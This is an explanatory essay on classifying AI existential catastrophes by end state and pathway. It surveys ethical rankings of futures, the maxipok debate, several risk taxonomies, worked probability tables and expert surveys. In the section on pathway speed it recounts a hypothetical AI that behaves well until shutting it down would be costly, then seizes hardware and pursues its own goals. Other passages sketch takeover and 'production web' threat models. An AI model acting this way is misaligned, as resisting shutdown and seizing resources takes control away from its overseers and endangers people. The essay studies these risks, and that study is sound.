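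Without such proof, it may be impossible to tell which row of the table a future belongs in. A galaxy of digital workers might contain more suffering than anything in history, or none. Asking the workers might not settle this, because the experts in the survey expected some systems to claim experiences they don't have and others to deny experiences they do have.

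## Does ranking the end states depend on ethics?

Two people could agree on every fact about a future, including which of its digital minds can suffer, and still disagree about whether it is better or worse than extinction. For some classes of catastrophe, they would even disagree about whether the future belongs in the class.

### Which classes need a value judgment?

Bostrom points out that his 2013 scheme mixes descriptive and normative classes. An observer with no moral views could in principle identify human extinction or permanent stagnation by checking whether anyone is left and how advanced their technology is. Applying the other two classes, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, requires judging how much value a civilization could have achieved and how much it did.

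A future can fit a descriptive class without being bad. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe but accepts that some extinctions would be fairly benign according to some theories of value. An existential catastrophe could even be good if it prevented a worse one, for example if an asteroid killed everyone the day before a permanent hell would have begun.

Bostrom expects general agreement that humanity has failed if a few people scrape a miserable living in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. Other end states are harder to judge. Even if a reliable genie offered humanity any future it wanted, people could choose one that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed.

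Greaves reports that Ord and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt have suggested that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. The only existing definition that is purely descriptive is extinction, which she considers too narrow.

She warns that her own test, which uses the loss from extinction as its benchmark, works only if extinction would be enormously bad. Suppose somebody expects the future to be worth −10 and extinction to be worth 0. Extinction then "loses" −10, and a threshold set at 50% of that loss is −5. An event that changes nothing loses 0, which is above the threshold, so it counts as an existential catastrophe, while extinction doesn't count because −10 is below the threshold.

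### Maximizing the chance of an OK outcome

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern for humanity, and says there are other moral ends too. With at least $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, reducing the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

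Maxipok differs from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever anyone does, so the worst case always includes extinction. Bostrom observes that maximin therefore implies that everybody should party as if there were no tomorrow.

Maxipok divides futures into OK and not OK, and ignores differences within each group. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a hellish future −1,000, and there is a 10% chance of the hellish one. A policy that replaced this with a 10% chance of extinction would gain $0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$, as much as turning certain extinction into a certain good future. Maxipok gives no reason to adopt the policy, because the chance of an OK outcome is 90% either way.

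### Are futures either good or ruined?

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Assadi, is about differences within the other box, among futures that count as OK. In their main example, terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove this risk but lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet the government is still the better choice under maxipok.

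MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with $x$ for the action and $b$ for the baseline. The effect is

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, here $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. The second is the change in how good the future is without a catastrophe, here $1 \times (95 - 100) = -5$. The total is −4, but only the first part counts under maxipok.

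This formula is incomplete too, because it gives every catastrophe the same value and so would leave out the effect of the policy that replaces hell with extinction. Including that effect requires another term, $(1-P_x)(C_x - C_b)$, where $C$ is the expected value of the future if a catastrophe does happen.

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, hardly any futures fall in between, and nothing anyone does can change that. They consider three arguments for it.

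One argument is that any civilization good enough to survive will drift towards the best possible state. A counterargument is that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

Another view is that value has a ceiling and a decent civilization would get close to it. A hundred billion people living happily, freely and at peace may seem nearly as good as anything could be. But there seems to be no limit to how bad things could get, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Roughly $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach. If happiness around one star almost reaches the ceiling, while misery keeps adding up across all of them, the worst future is more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best is good. Anyone who gives that future even a one in $10^{22}$ chance must then reach the alarming conclusion that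 humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a future devoted to anything else is almost worthless by comparison. Human experience gives this some support, as over half of respondents in one survey said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the premise, but say it wouldn't establish Dichotomy even if true. Different groups might settle different parts of space, and if only some found the best use, the total value could be anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum.

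Readers raised several objections on the EA Forum, under a summary of the paper called *Against Maxipok*. One was that maxipok is a heuristic, so it should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might follow, which a single counterexample can't settle. Another was that a weaker form of Dichotomy may be enough, in which most harmful lock-ins leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been. If the world government did that much damage, it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and maxipok would rule it out.

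A third was that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they would struggle to agree on which values to lock in. This seems right, though it supports maxipok as a basis for treaties more than as a way to judge which futures are better.

How much the dispute matters depends on how good a typical surviving future would be. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that if it does avoid one, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would then gain $20\% \times 10\% = 2\%$ of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future ideal would gain $80\% \times 90\% = 72\%$, 36 times as much. He says these figures are close to his own views, but that improving surviving futures may be harder than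 preventing catastrophes.

He is pessimistic about surviving futures because many things might have to go right. In his and Moorhouse's toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each factor averages one half, so the expected value is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3% of the maximum. They call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. On an easygoing view, most surviving futures are nearly ideal and maxipok is roughly right.

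The choice between these views also affects which futures count as catastrophes. A mature civilization stuck at 10% of the possible value might well be a flawed realization in Bostrom's scheme. But if people had expected only 10% all along, the same future would not be a catastrophe under Greaves's test, because nothing would have been lost.

### Four ethical views and four futures

The four end states are too broad to rank as they stand, since disempowered people could be comfortable or wretched and lock-in can even be good. It is easier to rank one specific future from each class:

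- **Extinction:** An AI system kills everyone painlessly, and no other minds replace them.
- **Disempowerment:** Ten billion people live comfortably on Earth, but AI systems without feelings make every important decision.
- **Lock-in:** A small group permanently rules a civilization of trillions spread across many stars. Most of its subjects are fairly happy, but millions are miserable.
- **Astronomical suffering:** Trillions of digital minds live in agony, and hardly anyone is happy.

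Sotala and Gloor discuss suffering and extinction under several ethical views. The rankings below extend their discussion to all four futures, based on what matters under each view.

| Ethical view | Ranking, from best to worst | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | Lock-in, disempowerment, extinction, astronomical suffering | Total happiness minus total suffering |
| Strongly suffering-focused | Extinction, disempowerment, lock-in, astronomical suffering | How much suffering there is |
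| Person-affecting | Disempowerment, lock-in, extinction, astronomical suffering | What happens to people who exist now, and to anyone else who would suffer |
| Rights-based | Probably disempowerment, lock-in, extinction, astronomical suffering | Which rights somebody violates, and how seriously |

The first two views rank the first three futures in opposite orders. Classical utilitarians think $10^{20}$ happy lives are as good as $10^{20}$ miserable lives are bad, so they favour a large, mostly happy dictatorship over a small, comfortable Earth. People with strongly suffering-focused views may believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Or they may believe that happiness is just the absence of suffering, an idea found in Epicureanism and Buddhism, which would mean that an empty universe lacks nothing. Milder versions, such as the view that helping people matters more the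 worse off they are, needn't favour extinction.

The future with trillions in agony ranks last on all four views, but only because hardly anyone in it is happy. If it had a thousand happy minds for every one in agony, a classical utilitarian who gave each life equal weight would rank it first, though it would still rank last on the suffering-focused view.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad because of how it affects particular people, and creating happy people benefits nobody. Extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the lives that never begin don't make it worse. This can change the ranking of risks dramatically. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often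 worth accepting.

Suppose that someone has 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them another 1,000 years. Building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of death is below 96%. A classical utilitarian would be appalled by a 96% chance of extinction, because extinction would probably also prevent an enormous number of future lives. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom, who proposed maxipok, describes the person-affecting view as one possible component of a more plausible, complex view, and doesn't endorse it as a whole.

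Rights-based views are the hardest to fit into the table. Sotala and Gloor note that astronomical suffering could violate a right to be treated well, or a right to autonomy if the victims had no way to escape. Killing everyone violates rights too, and permanent rule without consent probably does. But as with consent to disempowerment, whether an outcome violates rights also depends on how it comes about. If everybody freely chose not to have children, humanity would die out without anyone violating a right.

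The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, gives a different reason to care about humanity's future. He thinks we owe it some loyalty as a shared project that includes science, art and the search for a better society. By that standard, a comfortable but powerless humanity might be almost as bad as extinction if people no longer contributed to the project.

### When preventing extinction makes things worse

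Ethics can affect whether preventing extinction is good at all, as well as how good it is. Suppose an intervention turns some of the probability of extinction into a probability of survival. Survival goes well 98% of the time, with a value of 100, and hellishly 2% of the time, with a value of −1,000. Extinction is worth 0. For each unit of probability moved, the intervention gains

$$0.98 \times 100 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 98 - 20 = 78$$

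If suffering counts ten times as much, the hellish future is worth −10,000 and the result is $98 - 200 = -102$. The intervention is now harmful, although everyone still agrees about what it does and how likely each future is.

The gain becomes a loss when suffering gets more than 4.9 times as much weight as good things. Allowing for uncertainty about ethics, MacAskill's draft estimate is that bad things such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things. In this example, a weight of 4 gives a gain of 18 and a weight of 10 gives a loss of 102. However, the probabilities are invented, and MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks.

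The chance of the hellish future matters just as much. Preventing extinction is worthwhile if that chance is below about 1% with the tenfold weight, or as high as 9% without it. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that huge numbers of future lives would be worse than death, except perhaps where somebody created suffering as a threat, because people could choose to end their lives. But a digital worker might have no way to switch itself off.

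People who disagree about this intervention could still support a different one. Halving the chance that survival leads to a hellish outcome, from 2% to 1%, raises the value of survival from 78 to 89 with the ordinary weight, and from −102 to −1 with the tenfold weight. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that, like this, reduces one risk without increasing the other, so that people with different values can cooperate.

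Given moral uncertainty, Bostrom favors keeping options open so that wiser people can later decide what to aim for. MacAskill similarly wants society to reach "viatopia", a state from which it can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Keeping options open gives people with many different values a reason to avoid extinction and permanent disempowerment, since both take the decision away from humans. The argument is less persuasive to anyone who expects a powerful civilization to use its options badly.

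### Can the classes be neutral?

A scheme could avoid words such as "flawed" and "dystopia" and record only who is alive, who makes decisions, whether that can change and how much suffering there is. Someone would still have to decide that these facts matter more than the number of happy lives or surviving species, for example. Calling all the resulting classes catastrophes is a further judgment, and people who think nothing of value is missing from an empty universe would reject it.

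Greaves explains that people usually arrive at such descriptions by replacing evaluative words with descriptive ones that they think pick out the most important cases. This choice depends on their own moral and factual beliefs, so somebody with different beliefs might think the new wording leaves out terrible futures or includes harmless ones.

Even classifying an outcome as extinction requires a moral judgment if the definition depends on the worth of whatever replaces humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill, for example, count the end of the human population as extinction only if no "morally valuable successor" takes over.

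Greaves thinks that people with different values will either agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad existential catastrophes are and disagree about which events count. She doesn't think either is clearly better for discussion. For classifying end states, agreeing on the events first seems more useful, because a classical utilitarian and someone who cares only about suffering can then combine their forecasts, even if they disagree about how much to spend on preventing each outcome.

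## How do the end states relate to the pathways that lead to them?

To estimate how likely an end state is, forecasters usually have to consider each pathway that could lead to it. Researchers don't agree on a list of pathways. They have sorted them by the source of the danger, by who is accountable and by how quickly things go wrong, so the same catastrophe can fall into different classes depending on the scheme.

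### What the pathway-first schemes sort by

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort by source and name four:

- **Malicious use:** people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.
- **Organizational risks:** accidents happen at the organizations that build and run AI.
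- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

"Malicious" is a loose label here. The class includes terrorists who engineer a virus, governments that become permanent dictatorships after restricting AI to a trusted few to stop such terrorists, and people who set an AI free because they think it deserves rights.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by accountability. Their scheme is a series of yes-or-no questions about the creators of the technology:

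1. Is a single group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the class is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? If not, the harm was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the class is "willful indifference".
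5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If so, the class is "state weaponization", and if not, "criminal weaponization".

This scheme is modeled on the fault tree, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a system could fail. The scheme puts every catastrophe in exactly one class, provided that people agree on the answers to its questions. Critch and Russell point out that this alone doesn't make it useful, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover everything.

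Grey and Segerie classify risks by cause (misuse, misalignment or systemic risk) and by severity. Their causes also reflect who or what is responsible, but aren't limited to the creators.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts these risks by how they unfold. On the decisive pathway, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative pathway, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

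Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made people unsure what to believe, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust each other or their governments can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier problems threatened civilization by itself, but a society without them might have got through the blackouts.

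Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it a single class. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI causes it by succeeding or failing at something, and whether one system is involved or many. None of them is an end state, and Chin covers outcomes separately by tracing a chain from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In one chain, a superintelligent AI (the hazard) makes biological weapons and drones (the event), which leads to human extinction (the consequence).

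### One leaked model, several classes

Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story about a biotechnology start-up that builds an AI model to design cures. The model leaks onto the internet, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that spreads silently for months. By the time anyone detects the virus, it has infected millions of people, most of whom will die.

Hendrycks and colleagues present this as malicious use, and Grey and Segerie would call it misuse. Critch and Russell, however, ask about the people who created the AI, so the extremists hardly matter. The start-up expected to revolutionize medicine, so if it believed the model was safe, the pandemic was "worse than expected". If it understood the danger and released the model to researchers anyway, the class is "willful indifference". Whether the deaths count as intentional therefore depends on the scheme.

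Each answer is reasonable, since the extremists and the start-up both contributed. But none of the labels indicates how the story ends, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether anyone contains the virus.

### Lists that mix causes with end states

Some lists include both causes and end states. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, a post on the EA Forum, includes causes such as power-seeking AI, conflict and the spread of unreliable information. It also includes "AI-enabled dystopia" and technology that leads to extinction or unrecoverable collapse, which are partly or wholly end states. Another entry, s-risks from conflict between powerful AI systems, combines an end state with its cause.

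This makes a war impossible to classify with confidence until it is over. According to the post, a war belongs under conflict if it makes humanity less able to deal with other dangers, but under extinction and collapse if it is severe enough to cause either.

The dystopia entry has three parts. In "stable totalitarianism", a small group uses AI to subjugate everyone else. In "value erosion", competition shapes the future and leaves people powerless, even though they never explicitly lose control to AI systems. In a "lame" future, people lock in mediocre values or institutions because they haven't thought hard enough. A footnote matches these to Ord's enforced, undesired and desired dystopias respectively. The match is debatable, since another EA Forum summary treats a future that competition has emptied of consciousness as a *desired* dystopia.

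One reader objected that "AI-enabled dystopia" could cover nearly everything in the post, and suggested "long-term AI misuse" instead. That label would replace an end state with a cause. It would suit totalitarianism but not value erosion, which competition can cause without anyone misusing AI.

A mixed list can still be a good way to find overlooked dangers, but it is a poor basis for adding up probabilities because the same future can be counted twice. A future in which a power-seeking AI released a pathogen that killed everyone would fit both the entry for power-seeking AI and the one for technology that causes extinction.

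### One cause can have several endings

Bostrom's 2002 scheme groups possible causes by end state, and some causes appear under more than one. A badly programmed superintelligence is listed as a bang because it might wipe out humanity, and also as a shriek because it might take over and pursue its faulty goals in a posthuman world that realizes very little of what was possible. World governments appear under both crunches and shrieks. Nuclear war is listed as a bang, but Bostrom notes that people might survive it, and if they never rebuilt, the result would be a crunch.

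Several pathways can also lead to the same end state. The bangs include engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and asteroid impacts, all of which could end in extinction. Likewise, Baumann's different causes of s-risks can lead to the same suffering. Because one pathway can lead to several end states as well, the relation between pathways and end states is many-to-many.

Critch and Russell's story of the "production web" shows that the end state can remain undecided until late in a pathway. Companies use AI software first to advise their managers and then to replace them, because firms that keep human workers can't compete. Automated companies in industries such as construction, utilities and freight begin trading mainly with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Their goals are a rough mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software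 learned by imitating human business leaders.

Life gets better in almost every country at first. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on those companies for their basic needs and can't easily stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running out. In the best case, people shut the companies down and endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organize a defence. If the companies instead kept people fed but remained impossible to stop, the result would be permanent disempowerment. All of these outcomes belong to the class "diffusion of responsibility", because no single group is accountable for the web of companies.

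### Does a faster pathway mean a worse ending?

In Chin's examples, a sudden loss of control ends in human extinction and a gradual one ends with people losing their autonomy. These examples don't establish a general rule, because Chin presents each as only one possible scenario, assigns no probabilities and takes the extinction example from a work of fiction.

A sudden takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. In another story by Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI system behaves well until shutting it down would be extremely damaging, then secures some of its hardware and pursues its own goals. It endangers, harms or even kills people in its way, but it might have no reason to go after anyone else. A gradual process can also be deadly. The production web takes years to form and might still end in extinction, and in Chin's own gradual scenario, people who have lost their jobs can't afford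 what they need to survive.

Slow pathways can also lead to different end states. Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway needs a trigger and, by definition, ends in collapse. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs neither a trigger nor a collapse, since the economy could keep growing while people lose their influence over it. Chin puts both under gradual loss of control, which makes sense for describing how things go wrong but not for predicting the end state.

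Even the speed of a pathway depends on when one starts measuring. Chin cites the 2010 "flash crash" as a historical precedent for *gradual* loss of control. Interacting trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share prices, which recovered within half an hour. Chin calls this gradual because the market had taken years to become automated. The collapse in Kasirzadeh's story is also abrupt once the power fails.

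Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This makes a stronger case for the pathway than for the end state. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not much of a reason to expect it to be permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic.

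### Adding up the pathways

Bostrom describes a direct way to estimate humanity's chances: list the ways things could go wrong, give each a probability, and subtract the total from one. To find the probability of a particular end state, a forecaster also needs to know how often each pathway leads there. If the pathways $W_1, \dots, W_n$ are mutually exclusive and include every route to the end state $E$, then

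$$P(E) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(W_i)\,P(E \mid W_i)$$

In words, multiply each pathway's probability by the chance that it ends in $E$, then add the results.

Here is an example with invented figures. There is a 4% chance of an AI takeover, which is equally likely to end in extinction or disempowerment. There is a 2% chance that a small group of people seizes power, which always ends in lock-in. There is also a 6% chance that AI gradually displaces people from work and decision-making. Three quarters of the time this ends in disempowerment, and one quarter of the time it ends in lock-in, with a few owners of AI systems permanently in charge. The probability of disempowerment is then

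$$4\% \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\% \times 0 + 6\% \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 2\% + 0\% + 4.5\% = 6.5\%$$

The same calculation gives 2% for extinction and 3.5% for lock-in.

| Pathway | Extinction | Disempowerment | Lock-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Seizure of power by a small group | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Gradual displacement | 0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| **Total** | **2%** | **6.5%** | **3.5%** | **12%** |

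The rows and columns both add up to 12% because, in this example, every pathway reaches one of the three end states. In reality, people might defeat some takeovers or overthrow some dictators, so the table would need another column for recovery. It would also need another row for pathways that nobody has thought of, because without one the totals are only lower limits. Bostrom allows for such pathways by including "something unforeseen" in all four of his classes.

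### What the totals hide

The pathway totals alone show that gradual displacement was the most likely, at 6%, but not that it never ends in extinction. Totals of 4%, 2% and 6% are compatible with any risk of extinction from 0% to 12%.

The totals for the end states leave out just as much information. Gradual displacement accounts for about 69% of the risk of permanent disempowerment (4.5 of the 6.5 percentage points), though the total alone might make people think of machines seizing control. Similarly, conspirators account for only 57% of the risk of lock-in. A severity scale like Grey and Segerie's would be even less informative, since all 12% could count as existential.

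Even both sets of totals aren't enough to reconstruct the table. Suppose that AI takeovers always end in disempowerment, and that the 6% for gradual displacement consists of 2% extinction, 2.5% disempowerment and 1.5% lock-in. Every total is the same as before, but now all the extinction risk comes from gradual displacement. If preventing takeovers had no effect on the other pathways, it would eliminate the risk of extinction in the original table but leave it at 2% in this one.

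Each set of totals has the advantage that forecasters can agree on it even if they disagree about how to classify futures in the other. Suppose that two forecasters disagree about whether permanent rule by a small group is lock-in or disempowerment. Moving the 2% from lock-in to disempowerment would reduce lock-in to 1.5% and raise disempowerment to 8.5%, but the chance of a seizure of power would still be 2%. Now suppose that in 1% of futures, gradual displacement gives AI systems the positions they need to take over, and humans end up disempowered. Forecasters might disagree about which pathway this belongs to, but the total for disempowerment would be the same either way.

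### When pathways overlap

The formula gives the wrong answer if a future counts towards more than one pathway. If the 1% in the last example were already part of both the 4% for takeover and the 6% for gradual displacement, the true total would be 11% instead of 12%, and the risk of disempowerment would be 5.5%.

Pathways overlap a great deal in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible catastrophe that involves three of their four sources of risk: an AI race leads a company to spend less on security, one of its systems leaks, and someone uses it to do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition as separate pathways but warns that they are neither mutually exclusive nor independent. It leaves a placeholder for a formula that would combine them, because nobody has yet worked out how much they overlap or how they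 affect one another.

One solution is to choose a particular stage at which to separate the pathways, such as the event that finally makes the loss permanent, and treat everything earlier as a condition that makes some pathways more likely. An AI race is a good example. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would create three dangers:

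- A rival might get to superintelligence first.
- The race might start a war. Countries might let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons, and because AI is harder to count than missiles, both sides might think they would win.
- Humans might lose control of AI altogether, because racing countries would neglect safety.

These dangers could lead to different end states. A rival that gained permanent control of the world could lock in its power, a war might end in collapse or recovery, and a loss of control might end in disempowerment or extinction.

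A race therefore shouldn't have its own row beside AI takeover, because it would be an earlier part of many takeovers. Its effect should instead be included in the probabilities of the other rows. If the chance of a takeover is 6% with a race and 2% without one, and a race is as likely as not, the overall chance of a takeover is $0.5 \times 6\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 4\%$, as in the table. Grey and Segerie similarly call race dynamics a "risk amplifier", which makes other risks more likely and more severe. Hendrycks and colleagues count the race as a source of risk in its own right, which is reasonable because they are looking for places to intervene rather than probabilities to add.

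Making a pathway safer can also raise the share of its catastrophes that are permanent, which misleadingly suggests that the pathway has become more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a safeguard might mainly prevent the catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, made up of a 7% chance of one from which humanity recovers and a 3% chance of a permanent one. If a new safeguard reduces each of these chances to 2%, the share of catastrophes that are permanent rises from 30% to 50%, even though the chance of a permanent catastrophe falls from 3% to 2%.

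## What do expert surveys, laws and company safety policies sort by?

It is hard to find real figures for a table with a row for every pathway and a column for every end state. A recent survey of 272 AI experts uses categories similar to the pathways, but divides outcomes by severity instead of end state. A well-known series of surveys of AI researchers covers end states, but combines two of them in one question. Laws and company safety policies mostly don't use end states.

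### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their minds. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk. The researchers found them through their own database, recommendations from other experts, professional networks and a public form for volunteers. They could track responses only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they said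 they knew about, so only 34 people rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and may worry most about the risks they specialize in.

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had grouped 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Most of the 24 are causes or background conditions, such as misalignment, fraud, governance failure and competition between developers. Some are closer to outcomes, including environmental harm and loss of human agency. "Power centralization" fits both groups, since its definition covers the concentration of power and the inequality that follows. Extinction isn't on the list, and neither is any outcome defined as permanent.

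For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. The scale describes each level separately for ten kinds of harm. For physical harm, the levels are:

1. at most minor injuries
2. more serious injuries, but no deaths
3. 1 to 99 casualties
4. mass casualties, up to 1 million
5. more than 1 million deaths, or an "existential threat to humanity"

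For democratic norms, level 4 includes an authoritarian takeover and level 5 is "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The scale therefore includes end states, but only as examples of the worst level. They share that level with a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The researchers concede that the examples may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. "Severe" financial losses also stop at $10 billion while catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

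The experts did this exercise for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organizations carry on as they are and add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept this description short on purpose, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

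| Risk | What the label describes | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | What an AI system can do | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | The conditions in which people build AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | What people use AI for | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | A process and its result | 18.0% | 11% |
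| False information | What an AI system produces | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, they expected all 24 to be less severe, but still gave each at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance stayed above 10% for five risks: three of those in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

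### What the Delphi figures can and can't show

The researchers didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and adding up these numbers doesn't give it. Eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each would add up to at least 180%. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. If they overlapped almost completely, it might be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The risks clearly overlap a lot. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and a race between developers could make either risk more likely.

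The ranking also depends on whether it uses average severity or the worst case. Experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information. But false information is in the top five and misalignment isn't, because the ranking uses average severity and experts expected more moderate harm from false information. The averages were close, with 0.05 points on a five-point scale between first place and fifth.

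The survey answers are much less useful to someone interested in end states. An expert who gave power centralization a 20% chance of catastrophe might have been thinking of a permanent world dictatorship or a monopoly that cost its customers $100 billion. The five-year horizon makes permanent outcomes even harder to identify, since a regime that took power in 2029 would have had only a year to show that nobody could remove it.

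The study doesn't measure the risk of astronomical suffering either. "AI welfare and rights" was one of the 24 risks, but none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to use the human and civil rights category and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Experts found this difficult, and the researchers left the results out of their main figures. They also warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

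The percentages are so high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe meant at least 800 million deaths and estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Both differences probably matter, but the study can't separate their effects.

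### Asking about two end states at once

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, starts from the end state instead. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Some of them answered one of three versions of a question about the worst outcomes:

- How likely are future advances in AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.
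- How likely is this within the next 100 years? The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%.
- How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI systems to cause the same outcome? The median was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the answers to the third version should have been the lowest, or at most the same as those to the first. Instead, the median doubled. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and some of the difference may be chance. But naming a pathway may also have made the end state easier to imagine. If so, people's answers can depend on how a survey describes the cause, even when the survey sorts by outcome.

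Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of these questions. The 2023 answers are now dated, and they are better evidence of how wording affects responses than of what researchers believe today. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) looked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Nearly a year later, Saeri and colleagues were still citing the 2023 wave.

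A survey question that combines extinction and disempowerment avoids double counting, but a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment gives the same answer as a person who believes the reverse.

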